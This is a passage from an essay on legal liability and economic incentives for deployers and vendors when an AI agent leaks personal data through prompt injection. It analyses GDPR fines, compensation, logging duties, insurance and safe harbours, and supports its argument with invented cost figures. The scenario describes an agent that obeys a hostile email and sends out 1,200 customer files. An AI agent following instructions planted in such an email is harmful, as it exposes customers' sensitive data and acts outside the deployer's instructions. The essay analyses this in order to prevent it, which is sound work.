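The broker could also argue that no precaution would have stopped the hostile email. The European Court of Justice accepted that a controller isn't responsible for a criminal's attack unless its own failure to comply with the GDPR made the attack possible. But the controller has to prove that there was no causal link between its failure and the damage. In California, the customers must show that poor security caused the leak. If nobody can say whether a filter would have caught the email, the broker's argument fails in Ireland but succeeds in California.

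Tests could fill some of the gap. Suppose an expert gives a copy of the agent invented data and a good filter, then sends it the hostile email 100 times. If the copy still leaks 60 times, the broker could argue that the missing filter probably made no difference. The broker could not make the same argument about missing access limits, because an agent restricted to the sender's own record could never have leaked 1,200 files.

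### Recovering money from the vendor

Customers can also sue the vendor. Article 82 makes a processor liable if it breaches a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as security under Article 32, or if it acts outside the controller's lawful instructions. The second ground could expose agent vendors to claims, because an agent that obeys a stranger's email isn't following the broker's instructions. A vendor would argue that the attacker caused this and that its own security was adequate. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

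If the broker and the vendor are both responsible, a customer can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. Suppose the broker pays all 1,200 customers €100 each, and a court finds the vendor 40% responsible because its product had no way to restrict outside addresses. The broker would recover €48,000 of its €120,000. It would recover nothing under Article 82 if the vendor had met all its duties, and perhaps very little if the vendor was a startup that had gone bankrupt after the same attack hit its other customers.

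The contract might give the broker more or less than this. Some vendors promise to cover a client's losses from a breach, but many cap their liability, often at a year's fees. If the broker pays €6,000 a year for its agent, such a cap would limit its contract claim to €6,000. The vendor would probably say that the cap also limits what the broker can recover from it under Article 82, which doesn't address the question. The cap wouldn't bind the broker's customers, who never agreed to it. Ticketmaster and Inbenta settled, so no court divided responsibility between them.

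## Do these rules give deployers enough reason to prevent leaks?

A leak of customer files usually harms the customers more than the company, so a broker that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on prevention. Breach notification laws are partly meant to correct this. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, writes that they force companies to "deal with the true costs" of breaches. Whether they do so for AI agents depends mostly on how often leaks become known and how much the deployer pays when they do.

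### The deployer's calculation

A deployer's expected yearly cost from leaks is roughly

p × (q × (F + C) + R)

where

- p is the chance of a leak in a given year
- q is the chance that someone traces the leak to the deployer
- F is the fines
- C is compensation and the cost of responding, such as lawyers and letters
- R is the business losses that the deployer bears whether or not anyone traces the leak

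Suppose the broker could buy a control that cuts p from 4% to 1% for €12,000 a year. F + C is €800,000, R is €50,000, and a leak does €1.2 million of harm to other people. These numbers are invented.

If q is 0.5, a leak costs the broker €450,000 on average. The control saves 3% of that, or €13,500 a year, so it is barely worth buying. If q is 0.1, a leak costs the broker €130,000 on average. The control then saves €3,900 a year, and a broker that cares only about money won't buy it. In both cases, the control prevents €36,000 a year of expected harm to others, three times its price.

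The broker breaks even when q is about 0.44. The result is just as sensitive to F + C:

| F + C | Yearly saving if q = 0.1 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | €2,400 | €6,000 | €10,500 |
| €800,000 | €3,900 | €13,500 | €25,500 |
| €3.5 million | €12,000 | €54,000 | €106,500 |

If F + C is €300,000, the control would not pay for itself even if every leak came to light. If only one in ten did (q = 0.1), F + C would have to reach €3.5 million for the control to break even, which is a lot for a broker with €8 million in revenue.

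Deployers have more reason to adopt cheap controls. If keeping health notes away from the agent had the same effect but cost €3,000 a year in staff time, it would pay for itself even with q at 0.1. So the incentive is weakest for more expensive measures, such as having people review messages or rebuilding the agent.

The formula also omits the DPC's power to fine a broker for inadequate security before anything leaks. This power adds to the incentive, but a regulator probably won't inspect a small broker's agent without a complaint or an incident.

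### What a fine is likely to be

Under the GDPR, violating Article 32 or 33 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violations of the basic principles, including the security principle in Article 5(1)(f), the limits are €20 million and 4%. Both fixed sums exceed the broker's entire revenue. But fines must be proportionate, and noyb, a campaign group that brings many GDPR cases, calls significant ones "extremely rare".

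Average fines are not much more informative. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) counts 2,685 fines up to March 2026, with an average of about €2.28 million. The ten largest, all against big technology companies, account for €4.2 billion of the €6.1 billion total. Without them the average falls to about €710,000, which a few large fines probably still inflate. Inadequate security was the third most common ground for fines.

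Spain is a better guide to what a smaller company faces, because its regulator, the AEPD, publishes many small fines. The AEPD's *Principales hitos de 2025* reports 2,765 breach notifications and 77 proceedings over breaches that could end in a penalty or a warning, or one for every 36 notifications. Breach fines made up nearly 40% of the AEPD's total fines of more than €48 million, according to ECIJA's *Cyber monday flash* (2026), and teiss' *Spanish data watchdog imposed €20 million in data breach fines in 2025* gives a similar sum. That averages roughly €250,000 per proceeding but only about €7,000 per notification.

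The broker should expect to pay more than €7,000, since most notified breaches are less serious than an attacker obtaining health notes. The Spanish figures are also rising, from only 30 such proceedings and €13.18 million in fines in 2024, according to Devesa's *Reducción por reserva de capitalización* (2025). Being small does not protect the broker, since the same law firm reports that 70% of the AEPD's sanctions that year went to small and medium-sized businesses and the self-employed.

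However, the DPC regulates the broker, and it rarely issues fines. According to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), 1.3% of cases before EU regulators from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, and only 0.26% in Ireland. These cases include complaints and investigations of every kind, and many complaints are presumably unfounded, so the chance of a fine for a serious leak must be higher. British fines since 2018 total about £65 million, compared with €7.1 billion across Europe, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*.

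The fines that regulators do issue seem to influence other companies. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other companies. This evidence is fairly weak, because noyb wants more fines and the respondents were predicting how their bosses would react. Still, it suggests that one well-publicised fine for a prompt injection leak could have more effect than the averages imply.

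Compensation won't add much in Ireland. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports that the Irish Supreme Court, in *Dillon v Irish Life*, expected awards for distress alone to be "very, very modest". With a fine of €250,000, the broker would reach €800,000 only if it spent €550,000 on response costs and claims, or about €460 for each of the 1,200 customers. The €300,000 row of the table may well be more realistic.

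### Leaks that nobody traces

Nobody knows q. A leak can stay hidden because the deployer never notices it, or because the deployer notices and keeps quiet.

Prompt injection makes the first more likely, because a leak may leave no sign that the broker or a bank would notice. A q of 0.1 is a guess, but it seems plausible for a deployer whose vendor keeps poor logs.

In the master's thesis *The GDPR and Personal Data Breaches*, Aires (2025) says that many breaches go unreported because of inconsistent enforcement, administrative burdens and companies' fear for their reputations. Aires adds that severe sanctions can lead some companies to hide a breach to avoid a fine and others to report every trivial incident to be safe.

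Suppose that reporting a leak would cost the broker €300,000, and that hiding it would cost €1.2 million if the DPC found out. A manager who thinks only about money would hide the leak if the chance of discovery were below 25%. This broker would be foolish to hide it, because the vendor has already told it about the leak in writing, and an employee or a customer could complain. A deployer that found the leak in its own logs would be more tempted to hide it.

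### What happened when American states passed breach laws

American breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 5.7% on average, according to the manuscript version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare states with and without them. They used identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and half-year to give 800 observations, and controlled for fixed differences between states and for changes over time. An earlier version with data up to 2007 had found a reduction of only 2%, as Schneier reported at the time.

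The laws could have worked by leading people who received letters to freeze their credit or warn their bank, or by leading companies to improve their security so they wouldn't have to send letters. The estimate combines both effects, so it doesn't measure how much companies improved their security. Counting reported breaches wouldn't measure that either, because the laws themselves make companies report more of them.

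Some evidence in the same paper suggests that R and the harm to reputation are small. One study it cites found that a company's share price fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and the effect was short-lived. Another found that companies' sales rose after a security breach, compared with those of companies that had none.

Aniket Kesari compared breach notification laws by what they required. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, requiring companies to tell consumers and letting people sue each had a small effect. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut reported identity theft by about 10%. Laws that didn't exclude low-risk breaches increased reported identity theft by 4%.

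Kesari called that last result surprising. One possible reason is that people ignore letters when they get too many. Another is that letters lead people to check their accounts more carefully and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would raise the count even if thefts did not increase.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled". Identity theft is also a poor measure of the harm in the broker's case, because a note about a back operation isn't enough to open a bank account in someone's name. These studies make it plausible that notifying regulators does some good, but nobody has measured the effect on leaks of sensitive files, let alone leaks by AI agents.

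### Why notifications rose in Spain

In the first half of 2026 the AEPD received 3,027 breach notifications, up 138% on the same period of 2025, according to El Derecho's *AEPD recibe más de 3.000 notificaciones de brechas de datos personales* (2026). By the end of August the total was 4,556, up 163%. Neither AI nor greater honesty among companies explains the monthly figures very well.

The AEPD received about 230 notifications a month in 2025, and the figures for January and February 2026 were close to that. The number then jumped to 786 in March. The AEPD's *Marzo 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) explains that an incident at a single processor can cause a breach at many controllers, and says this happened prominently that month. The next peak was 919 in July, and the AEPD's *Julio 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) attributes much of it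 to hotels and their booking software. Criminals obtained reservations and used them to send guests fake payment demands. March and July account for about half of the increase over the first seven months.

In the AEPD's *Junio 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026), 185 of the 477 notifications that arrived through the online form added information to an earlier one.

If organisations had generally become more honest about reporting breaches, perhaps because of the extra proceedings in 2025, notifications would probably have risen more gradually. Attackers' AI agents may have contributed, but the AEPD didn't list them among its reasons, and it announced the first notified case involving them only in September, six months after the jump. Its monthly reports have no category for AI, so they wouldn't identify a prompt injection leak. Across Europe, notifications rose by 22%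 to 443 a day in the year to January 2026, and DLA Piper says the cause is unclear.

Shared suppliers are the most likely explanation for most of the Spanish rise. This matters for agents because one vendor may sell the same agent to hundreds of brokers. If one broker keeps good logs and finds a leak, the vendor can check the others, which raises q for all of them.

### Does the law reward poor logs?

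A deployer that logs what its agent sends out is more likely to discover a leak, and then has to report it and pay. In the invented case, the broker's expected cost without the control is €5,200 a year if q is 0.1 and €18,000 if q is 0.5. If good logs raise q from 0.1 to 0.5, they add €12,800 a year to the broker's expected cost, on top of the price of the logs.

The GDPR counters this in two ways. The accountability principle requires the broker to prove that its security was adequate, so without logs it will do badly in any dispute. Without them, it may also have to treat all 40,000 customers as affected, and so send far more letters and face far more claims.

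These are good answers once a leak is known, but before that they depend on q. For a broker with q at 0.1 to face the same €18,000 as one with q at 0.5, its missing logs would have to raise F + C from €800,000 to €4 million. The burden of proof is unlikely to raise it that much.

Regardless of what regulators do, logs can help deployers by revealing failed attacks in time to stop a successful one. In this example, logging would leave the broker better off if the warnings also cut p from 4% to below about 1.2%. That reduction is unlikely if nobody reads the log, but it may be realistic if the log is connected to automatic alerts and cut-offs.

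### Can vendors leave the cost to their customers?

The vendor can usually prevent leaks most cheaply, since it can improve the product for every customer at once. Suppose it has 500 brokers as customers and could add a list of approved outside addresses for €200,000 a year. If that cut each broker's p from 4% to 1%, it would prevent an average of 15 leaks and €18 million of harm to other people each year.

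If the vendor's contracts cap its liability at €6,000 per leak, preventing those 15 leaks saves it at most €90,000. The vendor would not add the list for that saving alone. The cap doesn't protect it against fines under Article 32 or claims by the brokers' customers under Article 82, but both are uncertain.

Contracts could in principle solve this. The list costs €400 per broker and saves each one €3,900 a year even with q at 0.1, so every broker should be willing to pay that much more for the safer product. But a broker can't easily tell which product is safer, so if every vendor advertises strong protection, the broker has little reason to pay extra for the one that provides it.

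In the Spanish hotel cases, the AEPD concluded that the measures in use were evidently inadequate and said that booking software suppliers should provide effective two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But it reminded the hotels that they may use only suppliers that can guarantee adequate security. A small hotel can hardly inspect its booking software, though suppliers might add a security feature if many hotels asked for it. CMS sees growing scrutiny of how companies manage their vendors, which should give customers more reason to ask for such features.

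After the March incident, the AEPD recommended that a processor generally notify the regulator on behalf of all the controllers if the breach affects people in the same way. This saves hundreds of small companies from writing the same report and identifies the vendor to the regulator immediately. The contract has to provide for this arrangement in advance.

### Would a higher threshold hide early warnings?

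Under the Digital Omnibus, controllers would notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. DLA Piper finds this understandable because notifications have overwhelmed regulators, who want to focus on serious incidents. At an event held by the Spanish privacy professionals' association APEP·IA (2026), the speaker Pérez Catalán expressed concern about this limit.

The hotel breaches are a good reason to worry. Of the 888 notifications that reached the AEPD through its form in July, about four in five were for breaches that affected fewer than 1,000 people. Together they pointed to a common weakness in booking software. If each hotel had decided its own leak was minor and not reported it, the AEPD might have taken much longer to notice that weakness.

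Many hotels might have decided that. The AEPD considers these breaches high-risk, yet the organisations rated the consequences as high or very high in only 58 of the 888 notifications, as low in 485 and as unknown in 151. Severity is only one part of risk, and the AEPD doesn't say how many of the 888 came from hotels. Even so, many hotels seem to have judged their breaches less serious than the regulator did. Brokers that share an agent vendor could make the same mistake, particularly if their logs didn't show what had leaked.

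People can also receive too many warnings. Spanish organisations reported sending more than 71 million breach messages in the first half of 2026, in a country of about 49 million. But Article 34 already limits those messages to high-risk breaches, and the Omnibus would not change that limit, so customers' fatigue does not justify telling regulators less. Kesari's two findings fit this distinction between notifying customers and notifying regulators reasonably well if the harm from low-risk notices comes from letters to consumers, which is unclear from the abstract.

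Regulators could reduce their workload and still see patterns across breaches. HIPAA lets American clinics report small breaches once a year, and something similar could work for low-risk breaches in the EU, perhaps monthly so that warnings aren't out of date when they arrive. Aires prefers a two-stage model like NIS2's, which would help deployers who need time to establish the facts but wouldn't reduce the number of reports.

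### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to prevent leaks. Suppose the broker's F + C of €800,000 consists of a €300,000 fine, which it can't insure, and €500,000 of compensation and response costs. A policy covers all but the first €50,000 of those compensation and response costs. With q at 0.5, the €12,000 control now saves the broker only €6,750 a year, so it is no longer worth buying.

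The other €6,750 of savings goes to the insurer. If the insurer cut the premium by at least €5,250 for brokers that had the control, brokers would again choose to buy it. To do that, the insurer would need to know which controls work and check that the broker keeps them switched on. Insurers have experience doing this for two-factor authentication and backups, but they have very few claims involving AI agents on which to base a discount.

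Some insurers are excluding AI instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. The broker may still have cover, because a separate cyber policy is more likely to cover a data leak, but it should check the definitions. If the policy pays only for "unauthorised access", the insurer could argue that the access was authorised because the agent had a valid login. That argument fails under Article 4(12) but might succeed under a contract.

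With an insurance exclusion, the broker again keeps the full €13,500 of savings from the control, which gives it a reason to buy the control. But the people whose data leaked may get nothing if the broker can't afford their compensation and has no insurer to pay it.

### Requiring agents to keep logs

Requiring logs is the most direct way to raise q. Deployers of high-risk systems under the AI Act will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the broker's agent probably isn't high-risk. Lawmakers could extend a similar duty to any agent that can both open personal data and send information out.

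A useful log would record which customers' files the agent opened, and the time, destination and content of everything it sent. If such logs raised q from 0.1 to 0.5, the broker would have reason to buy the €12,000 control even though no rule mentioned it. Such logs would also end the advantage that deployers with poor logs now have over more careful competitors.

Encrypting the content, keeping the key away from the agent and deleting old entries would reduce the risk of someone stealing the log. Small deployers can't build such a log for a hosted agent, so the duty would have to apply to vendors too.

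### Notice of repaired flaws

Lawmakers could also require vendors to tell customers when they fix a flaw that might have exposed customer data, and to give the dates the flaw was open. Deployers would then know when to search their records.

Security specialists often worry that announcing a flaw helps attackers. This risk is serious for installed software, because many users are slow to update, but smaller for a hosted agent, where the vendor's fix protects every customer at once. A more practical concern is that a vendor that changes its filters every week could send customers too many notices, so the duty to disclose should probably cover only flaws that would have let data leak.

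The notice is of little use to a deployer that no longer has the records, so the duties to give notice and to keep records need to go together. EchoLeak became public five months after its discovery, and a deployer that kept logs for only 30 days could not have checked most of that period.

### Safe harbours for named defences

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a stated standard. Ohio has had one since 2018. It gives businesses a defence to certain breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework. The GDPR has nothing as strong. Approved codes of conduct and certificates can help a controller show that it complies, but they don't bind the regulator.

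A short list of safeguards for agents, such as contacting only approved outside addresses and opening only the sender's own file, would give deployers certainty. A small broker could follow the list without having to work out what "appropriate" means, and vendors would have a clear reason to build those features.

If the €12,000 control removed F + C completely, it would save the broker €17,500 a year instead of €13,500 with q at 0.5. With q at 0.1, it would save €4,700 instead of €3,900, which is still far less than the control costs, because the broker would seldom face a penalty even without it.

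A badly chosen standard could also do harm. American breach laws already contain a kind of safe harbour for encrypted data, and Kesari found less reported identity theft in states that had closed loopholes in it. A list of approved filters or models would go out of date within months because test results change so quickly. A standard based on limits on what an agent can open and where it can send data should last longer. Waiving only the fine would also be fairer, because customers could still claim compensation.

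### Stricter liability

Lawmakers could make deployers pay compensation whenever their agent leaks personal data, even if the deployers prove that their security was appropriate. Customers would no longer have to argue about whether the filters and permissions were adequate. Deployers would also have to consider whether using an agent was worth the risk at all, which they can now ignore once their security meets the legal standard.

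The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a step in this direction for producers. It covers software, doesn't require proof of fault, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. But it only compensates for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, so someone who is merely anxious about a leak would have no claim.

Stricter liability would also make poor logs more attractive. If it doubled F + C to €1.6 million, a broker without the control would save €25,600 a year by keeping q at 0.1 instead of 0.5, twice as much as before. Stricter liability should therefore come after a logging duty, if at all. A broker with €500,000 in assets also can't pay €1.6 million, and raising liability beyond what it can pay doesn't change its incentives. Compulsory insurance would deal with that problem, but only if insurers could not exclude AI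 from the policy.
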